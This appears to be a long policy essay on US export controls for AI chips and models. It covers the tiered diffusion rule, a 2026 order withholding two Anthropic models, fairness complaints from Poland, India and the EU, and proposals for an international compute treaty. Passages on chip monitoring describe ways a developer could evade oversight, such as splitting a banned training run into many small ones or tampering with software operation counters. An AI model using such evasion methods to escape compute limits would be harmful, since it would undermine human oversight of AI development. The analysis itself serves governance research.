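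The study offers less hope that allies would help enforce country caps. It examined whether they could restrict China, whereas the caps restricted countries like Malaysia and Poland. German officials said that their export controls apply in principle to every country and that singling one out requires sanctions. In practice, they said, EU members and other allies are exempt from Germany's own additions to the control list. Germany could therefore probably require licences for AI chips and treat some destinations more leniently. It would have much more trouble justifying a published quota for Malaysia, and it could hardly ration chips to Poland, which is also in the EU's single market.

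### Acting alone or acting together

| Route | Who must agree | How long it took or can take |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of November 2026 | US government departments | Three days from public filing to legal force |
| Equipment controls in Japan and the Netherlands | Three governments | 9 and 11 months after the US controls |
| New item on the Wassenaar lists | Every member, including Russia | Up to three years |

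Speed matters a great deal when buyers can stockpile. A BIS rule that takes effect in three days gives them almost no time, whereas Chinese factories had months to buy Japanese and Dutch machines before those countries' controls took effect. BIS can also correct a mistake quickly, and it doesn't have to weaken a rule to win over the most reluctant government.

The main drawback of acting alone is that it gives other countries a reason to stop using American technology. The Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls* argues that the foreign direct product rule alienates allies and that companies can escape it by removing American parts from their supply chains. ECIPE's *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation and Global Trade* makes the same point about chip companies outside the United States.

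Redesigning supply chains for advanced AI chips is very hard, because the buyer would need a designer that doesn't use American software and a factory without American machines. Choosing an open chip architecture such as RISC-V would not be enough, because TSMC would still make the chip with American equipment. China has tried hardest to do without foreign suppliers. But six years after TSMC officially stopped supplying Huawei, Huawei still produced only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power and relied partly on foreign parts.

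That record suggests that the American position in AI chips will last for some years, but not that Washington can use it as often as it likes. A toolmaker in Germany or South Korea may find it much easier to replace one American component than Huawei found it to replace TSMC. Under a very broad rule, removing only some American parts is useless for now, because the machine is still covered. But such a rule also gives more companies a reason to try to remove all of them.

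Other governments can copy the method. China's export control regulation, in force since December 2024, lets Beijing control goods made abroad with Chinese technology. Two days after it took effect, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A Malaysian manufacturer that uses both American machines and Chinese technology could eventually need permission from both governments.

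When several countries make a product, joint controls are harder to undercut than one country's alone. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China couldn't buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. This is a strong argument for joint controls on equipment and memory, but a weaker one for joint caps on AI chips, since the allies had no comparable chips to sell. For those chips, the US needed allied help mainly to catch smugglers and to slow the growth of a Chinese alternative.

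Joint controls also require partners to trust that Washington will keep its commitments. The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule four months after BIS issued it. A government that had changed its own law to match would have had to explain to its companies why they still faced limits that American companies did not. Negotiating a new agreement has also become harder. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes how BIS restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut staff contact with foreign governments and lost officials who had negotiated earlier deals. Wolf has argued since 2022 for a new regime among a smaller group of countries, but BIS would need experienced negotiators to build it.

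### The order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what the order means for other countries' cyber defence.

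Concern that the models could carry out cyberattacks reportedly prompted the order. It came on 12 June, and the models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a law firm's note cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A British or Japanese company did not qualify just because its country was a close ally, although both countries had been in tier 1 under the diffusion rule.

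The order weakens one argument for the caps. Supporters said that a country with few chips could still use the best American models over the internet. That was true in January 2025, but seventeen months later the Commerce Department restricted that access for every country.

It also shows that one country can cut others off more abruptly from hosted models than from chips. A country that can't buy new chips still has its old ones, but it can lose access to a hosted model in a day. A hospital or cyber defence agency that had built its systems around such a model would have had to find a replacement immediately.

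The order is weaker evidence about how Washington intends to treat its allies. American users lost access too, and the worldwide shutdown happened partly because Anthropic could not sort its customers. Nothing suggests that officials meant to punish Europe or Japan. But an ally planning its cyber defences has to consider what Washington can do in an emergency as well as what it intends, and the order showed that Washington could cut off access without consulting anyone.

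Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries cannot respond by building their own frontier models. The cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and the United States and China control most of the computing power it requires. They recommend cheaper protection, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing power and open-weight models that a country can run itself.

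The open models have become good enough to be a serious option. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100 chips. Running the model takes some extra memory, which brings the total to three ordinary servers. Almost any government could have bought that many chips under the diffusion rule's exemption for small buyers.

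A government that did so would be protected against another sudden shutdown, since nobody could remotely withdraw a model running on its own machines. But it would be running a Chinese model on American chips, and would still need the US government's permission, or at least its tolerance, to buy the next generation of chips.

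## Is it legitimate to rank countries?

Much of the resentment in Poland over the AI diffusion rule was about the country's rank itself, even though Poland had little practical use for more chips than the rule allowed. After the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said the quota had been about five times what Poland needed and called the dispute "a storm in a teacup", according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. Yet other Polish officials had spent months trying to change their country's placement. In PTI's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), Poland's society of computing professionals wrote that it could not understand why one of America's closest allies was not in the top category.

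Critics called the tiers unfair for four different reasons:

1. Washington had ranked countries at all.
2. It had not published its criteria.
3. The countries it ranked had no say.
4. A country had no clear way to move up.

A government could hold some of these views without the others. Poland made the last three complaints but hoped to join tier 1, so it can't have objected much to the ranking of countries itself.

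### Ranking countries at all

Governments already rank countries when they sell fighter jets to some and refuse them to others, and few people think they need the consent of those they refuse. Supporters of the tiers can make the same argument about AI chips, which also have military uses. Trade law leaves some room for this, because the main world trade agreement, which forbids most export quotas, has an exception for essential security interests. The United States says each government decides for itself when the exception applies, although World Trade Organization panels have disagreed.

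The comparison with jets is weaker when a Taiwanese factory makes the chip and a Malaysian company buys it. The United States claims the legal power to stop that sale too, but a country's right to decide whom it sells to doesn't obviously let it decide whom Taiwan sells to.

Supporters can also point out that American export rules had long sorted countries into groups. That is a good precedent for ranking countries, but not for the diffusion rule's particular ranking, which differed from the older one. In January 2025 Poland, Switzerland and India were in Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences, while Israel, Singapore and Taiwan were in the less favoured A:6. The diffusion rule placed Taiwan above the other five.

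The European Union had a special reason to object, because the tiers divided its single market. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 members outside tier 1: all 13 countries that have joined since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI* (2025) quotes a social media post that welcomed readers to the "new-old, pre-Second World War world".

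If a cloud company in Frankfurt had wanted to sell 5,000 used H100s to one in Warsaw, EU law would normally have let it ship them without a licence or a customs check. Under the diffusion rule, the certificate that tier 1 buyers had to sign would have required the seller to get an American licence first, and the chips would have counted against Poland's cap.

Members of the European Parliament complained in a formal question to the European Commission that the tiers endangered the EU's market and its common approach to AI. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) describes fears for plans to train models on European supercomputers. The certificate did set limits on renting chips to customers from outside tier 1, but only for training very large closed models, so most research would have been unaffected.

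Virkkunen and Šefčovič based the Commission's objection on the EU's close security cooperation with the United States. In effect, they argued that Washington had put 17 trustworthy countries in the wrong group, not that ranking countries was wrong in principle. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, similarly complained that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

### One cap for Singapore, Yemen and India

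Some countries objected to being treated differently from their neighbours. Others could have objected to being treated the same as countries very unlike them. An Indian defence research institute discussed this in MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, under the heading "The New Hierarchies of Access". It noted that Singapore, which it called a trusted American ally, was in the same tier as Yemen, which it blamed for attacks on American tankers. (The attackers were the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen but is not its internationally recognised government.)

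BIS gave tier 2 countries, including Singapore and Yemen, what it called "uniform default country allocations", but it had not found the two equally risky. A licensing officer could still have refused a suspicious buyer in Yemen, where few companies would have wanted thousands of H100s anyway. The shared cap offered Yemen very little benefit and could have harmed Singapore considerably.

This weakens the argument that ranking only reflects differences in the risk of diversion. That risk does vary between countries, but it varies within tier 2 at least as much as between Norway and Poland. A system that followed risk closely would have needed more than three groups, or a separate judgement about each country.

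A uniform cap also treats states equally, but not their people. Fifty thousand H100s come to about one for every 120 people in Singapore, every 800 in Yemen and every 29,000 in India. The Indian institute thought the rule would make it harder for India to build a planned supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, although 10,000 H100s would have used only a fifth of the basic cap. It also conceded that most tier 2 countries did not yet need as many chips as they could have bought. Its more serious concern was that a country could get a larger cap only by bringing its policies closer to Washington's. That condition would be hard for India to accept, because it has avoided formal alliances since independence.

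Still, a published cap has a clear advantage over private deals for countries with little to offer. Kenya would have had the same basic cap as the United Arab Emirates, with a presumption of approval up to that number, and would not have had to offer anything in return. When Washington negotiated with the Gulf states instead, they got their chips partly by promising investments that Kenya could not afford. Objections to ranking also apply to such deals, because officials who bargain with each country also rank them, but in private.

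### Did BIS publish its criteria?

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two tests for tier 1, so the complaint that it gave no criteria is not quite right. The country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. The country also had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests the United States shared with its allies and partners.

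A few pages later, when explaining the controls on model weights, BIS described the second test differently. It required an ecosystem that would encourage uses of AI with significant economic benefits, and did not mention shared security interests. Companies in Singapore, Switzerland and India could plausibly meet that version. BIS did not say which version it had applied, and it published no findings about any country.

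Outsiders therefore had to guess at the real criteria, and the list does not fit any of the obvious ones.

| Possible criterion | In tier 1 without meeting it | Outside tier 1 despite meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty alliance with the United States | Ireland, Taiwan | Poland, Portugal |
| Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls | Taiwan | Poland, Switzerland, India |
| A significant role in the chip industry | New Zealand | Israel, Singapore, Malaysia |

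The Diplomat suggested another criterion, that the 18 partners had explicitly aligned themselves with American policy on China. That doesn't easily explain why BIS left Lithuania out of tier 1, since China had blocked Lithuanian exports after the country let Taiwan open a representative office in 2021. BIS may have combined several criteria, or relied on intelligence about how well each country enforced its export laws, but nobody outside the government could check.

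*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, called the basis for tier 1 "unclear" and questioned the omission of Israel, Switzerland and many EU countries. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, complained that the "arbitrary nature" of American decisions created long-term uncertainty, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025).

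BIS might have had good reasons not to publish its findings. A public account of weak customs enforcement in Hungary, for example, would embarrass an ally and help smugglers. But this does not explain why BIS could not give the findings privately to Poland, whose embassy, PAP reported at the time, had asked for them. The export control law that BIS cited as its authority also directs the agency to make its rules "transparent, predictable, and timely". The choice of countries was not transparent, although the published cap of 790 million TPP was predictable.

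### Did the affected countries have a say?

BIS wrote that it had spent a year studying the question with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and technical experts. It did not mention consulting any foreign government. Poland's digital ministry had complained that nobody consulted it, although, as Small Wars Journal (2025) points out, Poland's security cooperation with the United States had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

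American law did not require BIS to consult anyone outside the government before issuing the rule, because Congress has exempted export control rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and consider comments first. BIS did invite comments afterwards, until 15 May 2025, the day exporters had to start complying. Foreign companies and governments could comment too. The Commission had told the Biden administration of its concerns by the day of the announcement. These governments could therefore object before the rule affected them, but only to officials who had already made the list and did not have to reply.

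Secrecy can be sensible for controls on China, because advance warning lets Chinese buyers stockpile chips, but it is harder to justify for Poland. BIS gave exporters four months before they had to comply, so it was evidently willing to accept some stockpiling. BIS could also have asked Poland about its export controls without revealing the size of the caps.

### Was there a way up?

BIS set out in detail what a company in tier 2 had to do to become an approved operator, but gave the company's government much less guidance on how to earn a larger cap. It promised to list the countries that had earned one through government-to-government assurances, but the list was empty when BIS issued the rule. A company applying for a licence could start the process by asking for a larger cap and naming officials in its own government for BIS to contact.

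In its explanation of the rule, BIS described no procedure for joining tier 1, no standard of evidence and no date for reconsidering the list. It promised to review the size of the caps every year for the period after 2027, but a larger cap would still have left a country in tier 2. A country that tightened its customs enforcement could hope to move up, but could not know whether it had done enough.

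Governments turned to ordinary diplomacy instead. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to a news report on Froggyweb. The Polish institute advised the EU countries outside tier 1 to lobby together, and hoped Poland could use its presidency of the EU Council to help. The Diplomat's essayist guessed that Israel and Singapore could move up if they firmly adopted American policy towards China, and that a country that cooperated too closely with China might move down. BIS's explanation doesn't confirm or rule out either guess.

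Carnegie had advised Washington to keep its criteria vague to preserve its bargaining power. That is a reasonable tactic for getting concessions on many subjects, but it works badly for getting countries to stop smuggling, because a government won't spend money on inspectors when it doesn't know whether Washington wants them.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The best-known agreement that openly divides countries into unequal classes is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help others develop it agree to do so. All members, including the nuclear-weapon states,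 also agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

| Feature | Nuclear treaty | Chip tiers |
|---|---|---|
| How a country enters its class | Its government chooses to join | Washington places it |
| Test for the top class | A nuclear explosion before 1967 | Two general tests, with no findings |
| What the lower class receives | A right to peaceful technology | Chips up to a cap, and more for approved operators |
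| Duty on those at the top | Negotiate towards disarmament | None for the United States; its partners must not pass chips on |
| Who inspects | An international agency | BIS and outside assessors |
| Way into the top class | None | None described |

Neither system has a way into the top class, yet nearly every country has joined the treaty. Being unable to move up seems to matter less when a country has agreed to its position and gets a promise in return that it can hold others to. BIS left access to American models over the internet unrestricted but made no promise to keep it so. When the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 cut off that access for two models, tier 2 countries could not point to any promise that Washington had broken.

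The treaty is not a model of fairness. Some governments joined under heavy pressure, and the five recognised powers still have their weapons more than half a century later. India has never joined, largely because it considers the treaty's two classes discriminatory. It objected to official hierarchies of technology long before the chip tiers, so an American official who offered it a similar bargain for AI could expect a cool response.

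In one respect the tiers were closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Buyers have no vote on what the group demands of them. But dozens of governments have to agree on those demands, and most buyers had already accepted inspections by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chip tiers were set by one government and were not based on a treaty.

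The comparison fails in a more basic way because a country can give up nuclear weapons without giving up any ordinary industry, while a limit on computing power may also limit how fast its economy can grow. Computing power goes into banking, drug research, weather forecasts and a growing share of everything else. The treaty restricts one use of nuclear technology but doesn't limit how much electricity a country can generate with it, and South Korea runs more than 20 reactors under inspection. A similar rule for chips would have let Brazil install as many H100s as it liked, as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them to train a forbidden model.

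BIS came closest to this arrangement with its approved national operators, who accepted inspections in return for more chips. But BIS also capped how many chips each operator could have, at a level meant to keep them about a year behind the frontier. Safety can justify that delay if each new generation of models is dangerous until researchers have studied it. The cap would then resemble controls on uranium, which is useful but hazardous above a certain level of enrichment. Protecting America's industrial lead has no equivalent in the treaty, and it is much harder to see why a country on the losing side should accept it as a reason for the cap.

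### Why enforcement depends on consent

A government that controls the supply can, up to a point, enforce its export controls even if other countries think they are unfair. TSMC officially stopped making chips for Huawei because it could not do without American technology, whatever its managers thought of the rule. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with American licence requirements that nobody in Malaysia had approved.

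But BIS can't search a warehouse in Johor, seize a truck in Poland or arrest a broker in Singapore. It needs local customs officers to check shipments, police to obtain warrants and companies to report odd orders, and they all work under their own country's laws. In a case over $390 million of servers, Singapore charged three people with fraud. If a Singaporean company had instead told its supplier the truth and bought more than the American cap allowed, it might not have broken any Singaporean law.

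In the example of the 5,000 chips sent from Frankfurt to Warsaw, there is no customs post on the border, and neither Germany nor Poland would have had its own reason to stop the lorry. BIS could have punished the German seller, most effectively by cutting off its supply, but it would probably have needed a tip or a company record to find out about the shipment. Polish officials who considered the cap an insult would have been unlikely to look for either, though they would have had good reasons to help if the chips had been going to Russia.

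Washington can therefore expect other governments to help more with preventing diversion, which many of them also want to stop, than with quotas on their own companies. Perceived fairness matters most for quotas, because American and local interests differ there. Nobody can measure how much perceived fairness would have affected the diffusion rule, since the rule's quotas never took effect.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a related argument about AI models. He thinks that when authorities restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and other sources that are harder to inspect. He cites other researchers, who counted only 30 countries hosting public cloud regions with GPUs. The argument applies less strongly to the diffusion rule than to a ban, because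 buyers in tier 2 had several lawful ways to get computing power. It applies most strongly to buyers who wanted to own large numbers of chips and could not get approval.

The rule of November 2026 shows that giving a reason has limited benefits. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS cited a risk of diversion. This gave Brazil a specific accusation to answer, which Poland never got. But the rule exempts American-owned buyers, and a Brazilian customs officer may resent that if Washington asks him to hold up a local company's servers while an American competitor's go straight through.

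## What the episode implies for an international compute regime

An international regime for AI computing power could aim to keep one group of countries ahead of its rivals, or to stop everyone, including the leaders, from building dangerous AI. The AI diffusion rule served the first aim. Under it, a laboratory in Texas could have trained a model with 10^27 operations without BIS's permission, while an approved operator in Brazil would have needed permission for anything above 10^26.

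BIS's safety argument for treating American and foreign companies differently is that a year's delay abroad gives researchers time to develop safeguards. That delay doesn't help if a model is already dangerous on the day an American company finishes training it. Anyone who worries mainly about such a model will want limits on American companies first, because they are the closest to building it.

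Some parts of the rule would still be useful for the second aim.

| Part of the diffusion rule | Use in a regime that limits everyone |
|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) as a unit | Counting chips, alongside a separate count of training operations |
| Exemption for small buyers | Yes, but at a far lower level |
| Security standards, stock reports and site visits for approved operators | Yes, if an outside body could also check American sites |
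| Permission for very large training runs | Yes, if it applied in the United States too |
| Controls on model weights | Yes, for models that members agree are dangerous |
| Headquarters test, 7% and 25% limits, half of all chips at home | No, because these only decide who is ahead |

### How low a safety limit might be

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one of the strictest proposals in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and argue that AI much smarter than humans would carry an unacceptable risk of human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People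 could keep using existing models, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be at a monitored site.

These limits are far smaller than BIS's. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s, running at 40% of their maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, would take to reach two thresholds.

| Limit | H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
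| Scher and colleagues' cluster limit | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| BIS's 2026 threshold for rented chips | 760 | 38 days | 10 years |
| Small-buyer exemption, one year's purchases | 1,700 | 17 days | 5 years |
| Basic country cap | 50,000 | 14 hours | 2 months |

A company that bought only the chips the diffusion rule exempted could therefore have taken less than three weeks to complete a training run that this treaty would ban. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the treaty's compute limit. BIS had no interest in a hospital with 100 H100s, but the treaty would require that hospital to accept monitoring.

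Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. Whether the plan is worth these losses depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the plan. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% might still want a treaty, but probably one with much higher thresholds.

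### Who would join, and what would they get?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to halt large training runs. A council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would decide which chips to control, sort buyers into classes and set quotas for them. National agencies would issue the licences. Governments would also limit total chip production, much as American drug regulators set yearly quotas for controlled substances. A registry would record how many chips each factory made and where they went.

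The export part of this plan looks a lot like the diffusion rule with a council in place of BIS. Much would depend on which organisation hosted the council. A G7 council would consist entirely of tier 1 countries, which the old ranking favoured. The OECD would add Poland, Switzerland and Israel but leave out India, Brazil, Malaysia and China. The United Nations would include them all but would be much slower to agree on a quota.

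In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes tying chip sales to countries' conduct. An International AI Agency would set standards for the largest training runs and check that companies followed them. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that complied with those standards. A country that failed to comply could do so later and ask members to reassess it. Belfield thinks the agreement needs only a few active members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply. A chip registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

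Gomes would begin in poorer countries. Development banks and other funds would subsidise chips for health services, farm advice and schools, with reporting built into the chips. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would check the reports. At first the rules would not restrict what anyone could train. Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size and check in periodically with the authority. The most capable models would run only on registered machines.

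These pilots would do little directly for either aim, since a Kenyan health ministry's chips, for example, are very unlikely to be used to train a frontier model any time soon. Their value would be political. Poorer countries would get chips they could not otherwise afford, and their officials would learn to do the checking themselves.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) studies the hardware that such regimes would need and suggests building the regimes in layers. National rules for cloud companies would come first, then bilateral arrangements between governments, and finally a treaty with its own inspectors.

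| Proposal | Members | What is counted | Who checks | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | G7, OECD or UN members | Chips made, sold and held; training operations | National agencies and international inspectors | Licensed chips and a common pause, with few other rewards specified |
| Belfield | Probably US allies, without China | Advanced chips and the largest training runs | An international agency | The right to buy chips in bulk |
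| Scher and colleagues | The US and China, then everyone else | Training operations and clusters above 16 H100s | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Assurance that rivals have stopped, and AI for permitted uses |
| Gomes | Poorer countries first, then a multilateral body | Training operations, recorded by the chips | Regional authorities | Subsidised chips and a role in enforcement |
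| Ansari | One country, then two, then many | Cloud records first, operations on each chip later | National regulators, then treaty inspectors | Left open |

### Could inspectors tell what the chips were doing?

Ansari rated 20 technical methods for monitoring and controlling chips. Some are ready or nearly ready, including cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on customers, chip registries and simple location checks. The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof that a training run was the one the developer declared, and switches that disable a chip.

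In one design for a counting chip, the owner receives an allowance of operations, and the chip deducts each operation it performs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner gets a new signed licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a software version could be ready within a year, but a skilled owner might tamper with it. A hardware version would be harder to defeat but take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely.

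Counting from April 2026, that means between late 2031 and 2034. These methods depend on a few governments having the power to tell nearly all chipmakers what to build. Ansari suggests they might lose that power by about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically). Both dates are rough guesses, but they leave little time to spare.

A treaty could begin before the new chips are ready. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the data centres. This takes more people and exposes more commercial and military secrets, so the obstacle is more political than technical.

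Dividing a large run into small ones is a more awkward problem. Ansari describes a RAND calculation in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate runs of 10^22. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at exactly that level. Fifty-eight groups of 16 H100s could perform the operations in under three weeks without any group exceeding the cluster limit. Training one good model across all the groups would be harder, but start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents.

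Gomes also disagrees with Scher and colleagues about old chips that lack monitoring features. Gomes would tolerate them during a transition, because they will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If that total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips in use today will be only 16% of it in two years. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right in the case of a strict treaty, because if inspectors missed just 1% of the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the 6,600 they missed could perform 10^24 operations in under five days.

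### Country, operator or cluster

A national cap is the wrong limit for the second aim because it ignores how a country's chips are clustered. Suppose Poland has 60,000 H100s in 300 data centres of 200 each, while Chile has 30,000 in a single building. A cap of 50,000 would restrict Poland but not Chile, although Chile is better placed to train a frontier model. A treaty against dangerous training should therefore limit the size of clusters and training runs, and make operators responsible for reporting and providing access. National governments would still have to let inspectors in and prosecute anyone who lies to them.

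The country is a more sensible unit if the goal is to keep a bloc ahead. A government can seize any chips on its territory, and the country's total computing power affects how widely its economy can use AI.

### Thresholds that rise and thresholds that fall

A fixed number works poorly for both aims, because the country cap would have become stricter every year relative to the rest of the world, while a fixed limit on training becomes looser as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. To keep out the same model after three years, the threshold for a training ban would have to drop from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^22, and the cluster limit from 16 H100s to less than one.

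Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing. That would work for a while, but eventually the panel would have to choose between allowing a dangerous model and monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues would avoid the choice by restricting research into better algorithms, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Such research would also be much harder to check than a building full of chips.

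BIS's threshold for controlling model weights was meant to rise as freely downloadable models improved. That is reasonable if the goal is to protect a lead, since a model provides no lead once anyone can download a similar one. It would be a poor safety rule, because a model is no less dangerous when a similar one is freely available.

### Published tests and a way to improve

Vague criteria may help the United States bargain, but a treaty body would need to publish its criteria so that members could meet them. It could still share sensitive findings only with the country concerned, along with a deadline for reviewing that country's status after the problem is fixed.

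Belfield's plan comes closest to this because a country's access depends on its compliance, but it does not remove the hierarchy. Belfield expects complaints about an unfair divide, and thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their purchases. Those countries would get a better answer than Poland did if the agency could also fail an American data centre.

### Rented computing power

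BIS's November 2026 rule applies to customers with headquarters or parent companies in China and other listed countries. A regime that limits everyone would instead be based on how much computing power a customer uses and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their contracts would need at least as much checking as ByteDance's.

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also make them verify large customers' identities, record the purpose of each project and report suspicious requests. But a customer can spread its work over several companies, none of which sees the total. To detect this, the companies or their regulators would have to share records across borders, and Ansari notes that European privacy law would complicate that.

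### When a large supplier stays outside

Belfield expects an agency without China because of general hostility between the US and China, fears of Chinese espionage and China's objections to the chip controls. China's absence would matter little to members if they only want to stay ahead of it. The agency could still raise security standards among its members.

However, it could hardly ask them to stop training larger models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose using export controls and sanctions against countries outside the agreement, and being prepared to disrupt a dangerous project by other means if those fail.

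The United States is also a large supplier, and it could leave a treaty as quickly as it dropped the diffusion rule. Built-in switches would make that risk worse if the United States alone controlled them. Ansari warns that importing countries will resist that arrangement, and mentions a proposal under which certain training runs would need approval from a majority of a fixed group of governments. Nobody has designed such a system in detail.

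### What governments have agreed

Official agreements are moving towards both aims at once. Under the first aim, the United States and eight partners agreed in November 2026 to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

Talks between Washington and Beijing come closer to the second. They grew out of the May 2026 summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* noted that Beijing had formally announced the dialogue but Washington had not. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue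 and incident channel*, adds that the next exchange on AI's risks and benefits was due by November. That month the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. As reported, none of these agreements limits anyone's computing power.

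On 28 July leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how each country could check the other's commitments through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, prefers a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel".

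### Did the diffusion rule help or harm the prospects?

One argument that the rule helped is that it gave treaty drafters a detailed text to start from. Before January 2025, proposals to attach safety conditions to chip sales were mostly outlines. To write the rule, BIS had to define a unit, an exemption, a reporting schedule and the duties of an operator with sites in several countries. Critics then found mistakes, such as the clause that left tier 2 sites out of the stock reports, before they could hurt anyone, so drafters could use those corrections too. Gomes also thinks the rule signalled that Washington was willing to make market access depend on conditions it could verify. Microsoft supported the security standards while opposing the caps, so at least one large company could accept the part that a treaty would need.

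The controls may also give Washington something to trade, since a country that sells everything freely has less to threaten with or to offer. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one.

The argument that the episode did harm is that it damaged trust. BIS used safety to justify a rule that also protected American industry, and a Chinese or Indian negotiator can point to that precedent when told that a new limit is only about safety. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 of a perception that such policies were meant to exclude the Global South permanently. Buyers have since seen Washington drop the rule, bargain privately with the Gulf states and put new licence requirements on five countries. They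 therefore have reason to doubt that any conditions they meet will last.

For a treaty that limits every country, the loss of trust probably matters more than the drafting experience gained. Competent lawyers could write another text in a year, but a government will not let inspectors into its largest data centres if it thinks their purpose is to keep it behind. The balance may be better for a club of allies, since the EU later accepted American security requirements in a trade deal.

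The diffusion rule accounts for only a small part of China's distrust, because the United States had barred China from the best chips since 2022. Beijing still agreed to talk about AI safety in 2026, with those controls largely in place. An offer by the United States to open some of its data centres to foreign inspectors would be a better test of whether the distrust can be overcome. The diffusion rule did not require such an offer.
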